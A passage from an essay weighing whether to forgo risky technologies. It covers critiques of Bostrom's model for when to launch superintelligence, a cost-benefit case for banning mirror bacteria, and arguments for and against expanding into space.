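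These numbers do not estimate how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who thinks a launch today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone should launch now under Bostrom's rule with delay, but wait about 22 years under Binder's.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Bostrom's paper drew far more criticism than the others, partly because he had spent two decades arguing for the importance of future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom say he was only working out what one view implies, while policymakers read the paper as advice to rush. A commenter added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

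Bostrom replied to commenters that he doesn't think this view is correct on its own, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. He also said that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but his critics argued only that people give future generations some weight, and that even a little makes a large difference here.

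One commenter worked through an example in which the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's rule is then to launch after eight months, which gives existing people about 1,120 more years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, leaving about 1,008, they could wait eleven years and cut the risk from 19% to 6%. This seems to be the most damaging objection to the paper's advice, because it keeps the rest of the model and changes only one modest assumption about what people want.

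Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says the catastrophe probability could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be barely acceptable, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that the now-or-never model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance.

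### Who gains and who decides

Averaging over everyone alive hides conflicts between people's interests. If risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a risk threshold of 48% for someone with ten years left to live and 11% for someone with seventy. He accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

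That argument assumes the worst off would get the treatments. A commenter asked what would happen if only the rich did. Suppose everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only some people get 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40. If one person in ten gets the longer life, the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 77%. If one in a hundred does, it falls to 25%, and if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires do, it falls to about 0.001%. Bostrom says who benefits, as opposed to when, is outside the paper's scope, but on these numbers it can matter more than anything he models.

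Others objected that people want more than years of healthy life. Jan Kulveit wrote that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. He said that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides on the operation without considering the patient's own preferences. Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

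Bostrom answered Kulveit that a patient who has the final say can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He expects the decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the useful question is how people might nudge it. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's complaint that a few companies could impose the gamble on everyone else. They would not have the right to do that even if the calculated life expectancy were favorable, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the odds are good.

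## Mirror bacteria

A civilization seems to have far less to lose by giving up mirror bacteria than by giving up superintelligence. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of these scientists had once hoped to create them.

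### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this property chirality. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that life on Earth uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. Biological molecules recognize each other largely by shape, so the mirror image of a familiar molecule often has no effect or a different one. Mirror glucose, for example, tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because human enzymes can't break it down.

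In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Given suitable food, it would live and reproduce as its ordinary counterpart does, but it would interact very differently with other living things. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules together. Nobody has made one yet. The WHO estimates that the ability to make one is at least a decade away, while most experts at a British government roundtable thought it would take at least several decades.

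### The warning in *Science*

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) is a short article that sets out the danger, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Its 38 signatories included synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and plant disease specialists. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most say they began as sceptics, and some were arguing against their own research plans, which makes the warning more credible. However, they had no mirror bacterium to test.

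Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria largely through molecules whose shapes fit together. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy bodies clear them. If the immune system barely responded to mirror bacteria, they might keep multiplying until they killed their host. Many animals and plants could have the same weakness, because most rely on handed molecules for defense.

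Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and repeatedly infect people, crops and wildlife.

Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they don't predict that this would happen. They judge the possible harm extreme because it could be global and irreversible. Doctors might protect some patients and farmers might protect some crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The WHO adds that most antibiotics would not work, because they too depend on handedness.

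The group asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria or any other mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards. Safeguards can fail through evolution or human error, and other people could later make a version without them. The group also asked funders to refuse such work, and governments to stop anyone from producing complete sets of the components a mirror cell would need. But it recommended no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine, and said that most research on synthetic cells should continue.

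### From a warning to a ban

Most official responses oppose creating mirror bacteria. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a February 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar signed a statement much like the original recommendation, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further by recommending a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, calls for international "red lines" well before anyone can build such an organism. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds scientific research, has said it will not support efforts to create one, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*.

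These are mostly statements, not laws. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group of scientists and policy specialists that is working on more detailed proposals.

The main disagreement is about how early to act and how much research to restrict. Zhu (2025), a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that restricting basic research now would be premature. He thinks it should be uncontroversial to prohibit anything, mirror or ordinary, that could endanger health or the environment. But he would wait for a milestone in research on ordinary cells before deciding on legal limits, because scientists would know more by then and would still have time to act.

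In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of waiting. They expect few reliable warning signs and think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so.

Zhu's argument is much stronger for research on molecules than for the organism. Restricting molecular research could delay useful drugs, but a ban on the organism gives up little even if it comes decades too early. At a 2026 debate in Geneva, a science-policy adviser similarly favored clear, narrow red lines over sweeping rules against every possible danger (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)).

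A ban might also be easier to keep than most, because making a mirror bacterium would take large investments and few people have a reason to want one. Sandberg's review of past bans found that both conditions help, but they may not last. The UN board expects further progress to make the work cheaper and open it to more people. Kalra and colleagues warn that some might dismiss the danger or imagine they could control mirror life as a weapon. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that a review process designed for legitimate researchers does not account for people who want to cause a catastrophe.

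### What people would give up

Most of the hoped-for benefits come from mirror molecules, not from the bacteria. Enzymes in the body break down mirror drugs more slowly, so a dose lasts longer, and the drugs tend to provoke a weaker immune response. Zhu says researchers are already developing dozens of candidates for cancer, infections and other diseases.

The case for a living mirror cell is that it could make these molecules cheaply, as ordinary bacteria make insulin. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) also mentions data storage and new bioengineering platforms as possible uses. Chiralpedia's *The Mirror We Build Defines the World We Keep* suggests that mirror bacteria in factories might be immune to the viruses that infect ordinary ones.

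| Hoped-for use | Possible substitute | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-lasting drugs | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Cost of the larger molecules |
| Bulk production of mirror proteins | Better chemical methods | Chemists cannot yet make some promising molecules at scale |
| Living treatments that the immune system ignores | Other kinds of cell therapy | Whether mirror bacteria would work as treatments at all |
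| Durable data storage | Mirror DNA made without living cells | Whether safety rules would limit the length of the strands |
| Breaking down plastic | Mirror enzymes on their own | Whether the enzymes would become pollutants |
| Factories safe from viruses | Ordinary bacteria, with some losses | How large those losses would be |

Bulk production is the benefit of mirror bacteria that is hardest to replace today. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), a summary of the British roundtable, calls it a key motive for developing mirror organisms and says that chemistry cannot yet produce some promising molecules at scale. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein. Scientific American's *Deadly 'reverse' cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* presents a scenario in which a team in 2036 has promising trials of a mirror drug and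 turns to mirror bacteria to mass-produce it.

WHO thinks advances in chemical synthesis could meet medical needs. This forecast could prove wrong for some drugs over the next few decades, but it seems fairly safe over the long run, since chemists already make these molecules and mainly need to make them faster and more cheaply. A similar forecast about substitutes for starships or digital minds would not be as safe, because nobody has built any.

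The loss from banning mirror bacteria is small only if the ban leaves people another good way to make mirror molecules. Mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could be one, but some scientists would ban them too. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and believes it would greatly speed up drug discovery.

Satisfying scientific curiosity is the only benefit of mirror bacteria with no full substitute, because only a living mirror cell could show exactly how such a cell works. Forgoing that knowledge is a real loss, but a small one compared with everything else a civilization might learn. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and which some people hoped to use for large-scale excavation. Project Orion's designers also hoped to use nuclear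 explosives to propel spacecraft to other planets. Nobody has proposed a comparable use for mirror bacteria.

### How small a risk would be too large

The retained share f is therefore very close to one, so the break-even probability, p* = 1 − f, is very close to zero. The values below are illustrative, and the first two use Bostrom's figures for delay.

| What only a living mirror cell could add | f | p* |
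|---|---|---|
| All future progress comes 10 years sooner | 0.99999999 | 1 in 100 million |
| All future progress comes 1,000 years sooner | 0.999999 | 1 in a million |
| The future is permanently 0.1% better | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even the first row is generous to mirror bacteria, because cheaper drugs would not speed up everything else a civilization does.

These thresholds assume that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. An outbreak might instead kill billions but leave survivors who eventually rebuild. If it destroyed only 1% of the future's value on average, each p* in the table would be a hundred times higher, so one in a million would become one in 10,000. On the total view, someone who expects humanity to recover should therefore accept a higher risk, though still a very low one.

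The risk is unknown, and critics have given several reasons to think it may be lower than the warning suggests. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) reports Dr. Perrin's complaint that the *Science* article neglected the immune system's capacity to respond, the complexity of what makes bacteria harmful, and the many drugs available. Zhu notes that some bacterial molecules are less uniform in their handedness than proteins and DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do. The British roundtable pointed out that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium might also stop it from causing some kinds of disease, and that nobody knows how these effects balance out. Participants at an American workshop in September 2025 held varied views on the threat, and one said that significant evidence was lacking (National Academies'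 *Mirror Image Biology* (2026)).

These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is likely, but they are not enough to justify building mirror bacteria. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 1% chance that the bacteria could cause a global catastrophe, and a 10% chance that they would ever be released through an accident or misuse. The combined risk is one in 1,000, which is ten times the threshold if humanity would probably recover and a thousand times the threshold if it would not. Even if humanity would probably recover, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the bacteria couldn't cause such a catastrophe to justify building them.

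The result is similar for someone who cares only about people alive today. Suppose mirror bacteria would give everyone an extra month of life, on top of the 40 years they have left on average. Across the world's population, that is nearly 700 million years of life, a huge benefit for any medical technology. Yet f is 480/481, so p* is only about 0.2%. If there is a 90% chance that chemists could provide the same drugs in time, p* falls to about 0.02%.

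Imperiale and colleagues reached the same verdict without this formula. They applied their own framework for judging risky experiments on infectious agents and concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but that the potential risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

### What would change the answer

p* would be higher if living mirror cells had an important use that nothing else could serve. If there were a 1% chance that such a use would double the value of the future, f would be about 0.99 and p* about 1%. Nobody has suggested such a use. Even if someone did, spending a thousand years looking for another way to achieve it would lose very little of the future's value, so a plausible idea would be a reason to study the problem rather than build the organism.

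Better evidence could also lower the estimated risk. Zhu raises the possibility that mirror organisms have always existed in nature unnoticed. Finding some would show that at least one kind can share a planet with ordinary life, though a kind designed in a laboratory might behave differently. The British roundtable concluded that many of the risks will remain poorly understood unless mirror life comes into being. Without such a discovery, then, a ban that lasts until scientists have compelling evidence of safety would be close to permanent. Researchers can still learn something from isolated mirror molecules, for instance by testing how immune cells respond to them.

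The most serious argument for making mirror bacteria is that a ban might fail, and people would then need defenses against them. But Adamala and colleagues say that researchers could study immune responses and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria without creating any. Zhu also hopes for mirror enzymes that could find and break down mirror organisms in the environment. These enzymes would be molecules, not cells, so developing them wouldn't require making the organism either.

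If developing some defenses did require living mirror bacteria, the decision would depend on how much those defenses helped. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone else will release mirror bacteria, and that experiments on living ones would reduce the resulting harm by a tenth. The experiments would be justified only if they raised the chance of a release by no more than 0.5 percentage points, whether through a laboratory accident or through someone copying the methods. A program that taught others how to make mirror bacteria could easily raise it by more than that. If mirror bacteria were already spreading, however, studying them would add little danger, and there would no longer be a good reason to refuse.

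## Giving up space expansion itself

Space expansion has no substitute on Earth, whereas better chemistry might replace mirror bacteria. On Bostrom's lowest figures for settled space, a civilization that never left Earth would have one part in 10^16 of the lives it could have had. Some critics still want humanity to stay on Earth for several centuries, or for as long as possible. They argue that expansion would make catastrophe more likely or fill space with suffering.

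### Deudney's case for staying near Earth

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the most detailed case in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that rockets have already made the world more dangerous, because nuclear missiles travel through space to reach their targets. He expects settlement to add new dangers, and Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, picks out his four main worries:

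- Weapons in space make nuclear war on Earth more likely.
- Building and running huge space projects pushes the world towards a single authoritarian state.
- Somebody uses the technology for moving asteroids to bombard the Earth.
- A colony on Mars turns on the Earth in a war that threatens civilization.

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford reviewed the book in 2022, and his review, also titled *Dark Skies*, explains the argument that space colonies could lead to tyranny on Earth. A world government with no outside enemies would not need to prepare for war. Once colonies existed, it would be one power among several, and fear of the others might make it despotic. Crawford replies that a world government would need strong powers anyway to deal with dangers on Earth, and that colonies could join a federation from the start. Messages now cross the Solar System faster than they crossed the thirteen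 American states in 1787. But inspectors or troops would still take months or years to reach most planets, so the federation would depend heavily on the colonists' goodwill.

Deudney would give up colonies on Mars and the asteroids, and large structures in space. He accepts communication and weather satellites, according to Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), and wants more space science and more monitoring of arms-control and environmental agreements. He would also keep defenses against asteroids, as long as no single government or company controlled them.

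He defines relinquishment as "completely forgoing a technology or activity", but he told Crawford that he did not mean forever. In the book, he accepts that humanity must eventually leave Earth to survive, and asks it to wait for at least several centuries. On the total view, that delay would lose little value, because on Ord's figures waiting 500 years would put only about one in 10 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

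Crawford's best objection is that the opportunity to expand might not last. If a pause had a 2% chance of ending that opportunity permanently, it would have to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. Deudney evidently expects a much larger benefit. Milligan doubts that anyone can predict the outcome so confidently, and sees no political route to giving up expansion even if Deudney is right.

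### Whether distance brings war or safety

Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, went much further in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* and summarized the argument in *Nautilus*. People who settled different worlds would change through natural selection and, more quickly, by redesigning their own bodies and minds. They would eventually become separate species with different languages, values and emotions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Without trust, each species would arm to defend itself, and its neighbors would mistake this for preparation to attack and arm in turn. This "security dilemma" can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

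On Earth, a government can break the cycle by punishing whoever attacks. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power the Leviathan. Torres thinks a Leviathan could not work between stars, because help would come too late. A call from the planet Gliese 581 d would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to arrive. Torres expects deterrence to fail as well. With billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and some weapons might leave nobody to retaliate. It could then be rational to destroy a peaceful neighbor before it became dangerous. Torres therefore favors postponing colonization and writes that "the longer the delay, the better".

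The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that interstellar conquest makes little sense. After a long and expensive journey, attackers would face defenders who could draw on the resources of a whole planetary system and could destroy anything worth stealing. Billions of other stars would be undefended. Fanatics could spread their beliefs more cheaply by radio than by invasion.

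Ćirković also expects engineered minds to leave aggression behind, since it comes from natural selection. This is less convincing, because competition between engineered minds could favor aggressive ones too. He has better reason to dismiss weapons that destroy galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release.

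His point about conquest applies to an enemy who wants to take something, but Torres's attackers act out of fear and only need to destroy, which is much easier. A 10,000-ton ship that hit a planet at half the speed of light would release roughly a third of the energy usually estimated for the impact that killed the dinosaurs. If the ship came from 20 light years away, the light from its launch would arrive 20 years before it did. At 99% of light speed, the warning would be about ten weeks. Any civilization able to send heavy ships between stars at such speeds could therefore devastate a planet.

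The philosopher John Danaher thinks isolation would still make war less likely. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), he asks why anyone should care what neighbors 200 light years away are doing if they do not compete for the same resources. Hobbes gave three motives for violence: competition, fear and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Distance removes most reasons to compete or to impress, but fear remains, and a neighbor's intentions become harder to check. Wars of conquest would probably become rarer, but pre-emptive attacks could become either more or less common.

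Distance has a clearer effect on survival. Suppose each world independently has a 10% chance of dying out in some period. A civilization on one world then has a 10% chance of losing everything, while one spread over ten worlds has a one in ten billion chance. *Space settlement and the time of perils* makes the related point that with enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a large future.

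The calculation fails if one disaster can reach every world, because more worlds mean more places where such a disaster could start. If each world had a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing something that killed everyone everywhere, 1,000 worlds would face a combined risk of about 0.1% per century. With ten million worlds, at least one would almost certainly release it within a century.

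Torres's argument that spreading into space could cause extinction therefore depends on whether anything can kill everyone everywhere. One candidate is a particle accelerator that makes empty space collapse into a more stable state, in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. Ćirković calls the underlying physics pure speculation. Hostile self-replicating machines seem more plausible, but inhabited worlds could fight them. If people had spread far enough, even the bubble could not reach everyone, because the expansion of space would keep it from ever crossing between galaxies on opposite sides of the reachable universe.

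Distance would protect colonies least inside the Solar System. The first ones would be few, dependent on supplies from Earth, and close enough to attack or be attacked within months. Deudney's warning about the next few centuries is therefore stronger than Torres's warning about the distant future. But messages between planets take hours at most, so a common government is far more practical within the Solar System than between stars. The danger is a good reason to establish such a government before the colonies can arm themselves, but a much weaker reason to give up colonies forever.

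### How long Earth would last

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, expect the brightening Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Other natural dangers could end civilization sooner, but guarding against most of them does not require anyone to live beyond Earth. The rates below are rough figures from Ćirković.

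| Danger | Chance per year | What would protect people | Must they live elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | 1 in 100 million | Telescopes, and spacecraft that can push it aside | No |
| Largest volcanic eruptions | About twice that | Food stores, shelters, food grown without sunlight | No |
| Stray neutron star or black hole | Very low | Distant settlements | Yes |
| Brightening Sun | Certain eventually | Settlements farther out or around other stars | Yes |

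Ćirković concludes that without extensive space technology, humanity could survive for only a tiny part of Earth's remaining habitable time, which seems too pessimistic. At these rates, about thirty asteroid impacts and eruptions of this size would occur in a billion years, but Baum and colleagues think some people might survive such disasters on stored food, or on food made from biomass or fossil fuels. If each disaster had a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 74% chance of surviving them all. Deudney's asteroid defenses would improve those odds.

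Those defenses might be more dangerous than the asteroids. The natural risk of an extinction-level impact over 300 years is about three in a million. If the ability to move asteroids brought even a one-in-100,000 chance of a deliberate strike on that scale, humanity would be safer without it for now. Crawford agrees that, if nobody governs space, an attack is almost certainly more likely than a civilization-destroying natural impact in the next few centuries. Milligan points out that defenders could use the same technology to deflect an asteroid sent toward Earth, so the worst of the danger might be temporary. Deudney wants joint control, which would let people keep the defense while making an attack harder.

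Baum and colleagues also compare civilization's possible long-term futures. They doubt it could stay much as it is for anything like a billion years, because it will probably either collapse or transform itself.

| Future | How long it could last | How large it could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Earth much as it is today | Until Earth becomes uninhabitable, at most | About its present size |
| Earth with far better technology | About as long, perhaps somewhat longer | Larger, within the limits of Earth's matter and sunlight |
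| Earth and a few small, self-sufficient colonies | Longer than Earth | Slightly larger |
| A settled galaxy | Perhaps until the stars stop shining, in about 10^14 years | Billions to tens of billions of Earth-like planets |

If ten billion planets each supported as many people as Earth for as long, a civilization that stayed on Earth would retain one part in ten billion of the potential of our galaxy alone. A civilization that stayed within the Solar System could support far more people. Newberry estimates that artificial habitats around the Sun could hold 2 × 10^19 people, about two billion times as many as Earth. But if other stars could support similar habitats, this would still be only about one part in 10^11 of the galaxy's total. As long as life in space is good on average, the retained share f is tiny in both cases and the break-even probability p* is almost 100%.

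### If the larger future would be bad

If life beyond Earth would be bad on average, the case for restraint doesn't depend on the risk of expanding. Let E be the value of a future on Earth, and B the value that expansion would add. Expanding with a risk p of losing everything is worth (1 − p)(E + B), and staying is worth E. If E is positive and B is negative, staying is better even when p is zero. Giving up expansion is then a gain, which grows with the number of galaxies people could have reached.

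The usual formula for p* is misleading here. Suppose E is 1 and B is −100. The value of expanding safely, V, is then −99, so f is about −0.01 and p* is about 101%, which seems to permit any risk. But dividing by a negative V reverses the comparison, so expansion would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 101%, which is impossible.

As with digital minds, the sign of B depends on both how likely bad outcomes are and how much they count. If bad futures are 99 times as bad as good ones are good, B is positive only if a good future is more than 99% likely. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about whether to leave Earth, because they weigh bad outcomes differently.

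Brian Tomasik, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, puts the chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This estimate considers only suffering, so a galaxy with enormous happiness and a little extra suffering would count as a bad result. It therefore cannot show that B is negative for someone who also values happiness. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* adds that expansion could multiply suffering by a huge factor even if the future does not go badly wrong. Kovic (2021) thinks some of the possible harms could outweigh all the good humanity might ever achieve.

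Pessimists' strongest evidence is how people treat animals now. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, a substantial fraction of which suffered in factory farms. They think this suffering plausibly makes the total value of the present world negative. Factory farms exist because people wanted cheap meat and the animals had no say, not because anyone wanted to hurt them. Space settlers might treat digital workers the same way, or spread wild animals to new planets without asking whether their lives were good. Tomasik notes that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway, so greater intelligence may not prevent such treatment.

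Optimists can point to Baum and colleagues, who judge total human experience today to be decidedly positive and cite research that found a reasonable quality of life even among prostitutes in the slums of Calcutta. Better technology could reduce poverty and disease, and meat grown without animals could end factory farming. Ćirković complains that Torres imagines vast simulations full of agony but ignores the happy ones that might outweigh them. He adds that wild animals would keep suffering on Earth if humanity stayed there and died out.

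The evidence about people supports expansion only if most future minds have enough power to protect their own interests, or if those with power care about the rest. Someone who expects powerless minds to far outnumber powerful ones and be treated no better than farm animals should expect B to be negative. To favor giving up expansion *permanently*, they must also believe that later generations could not fix the problem and that nobody else would fill the same space with something worse. Torres assumes that no other technological civilization exists. Ćirković replies that if one does, it could take everything humanity left and might cause even more suffering.

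Someone unsure whether B is positive or negative has the same reason to wait as with digital minds. Suppose there is a 55% chance that settled space would be good and a 45% chance that it would be equally bad. Ignoring background risk, even a million-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future to just above 55.001%.

In *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), Caleb Peppiatt proposes that nobody take an effectively irreversible step, such as founding an independent colony that can expand or launching self-replicating probes, until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. This would block the most dangerous steps while still allowing exploration. But it could become a permanent ban, since nobody can demonstrate today how settlers will behave in a million years. Tomasik, despite his pessimism, is more willing to compromise and would let others expand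 into space in exchange for safeguards. If he is right that many people want to go, bargaining over how they treat the minds they create may prevent more suffering than trying to stop them from going.
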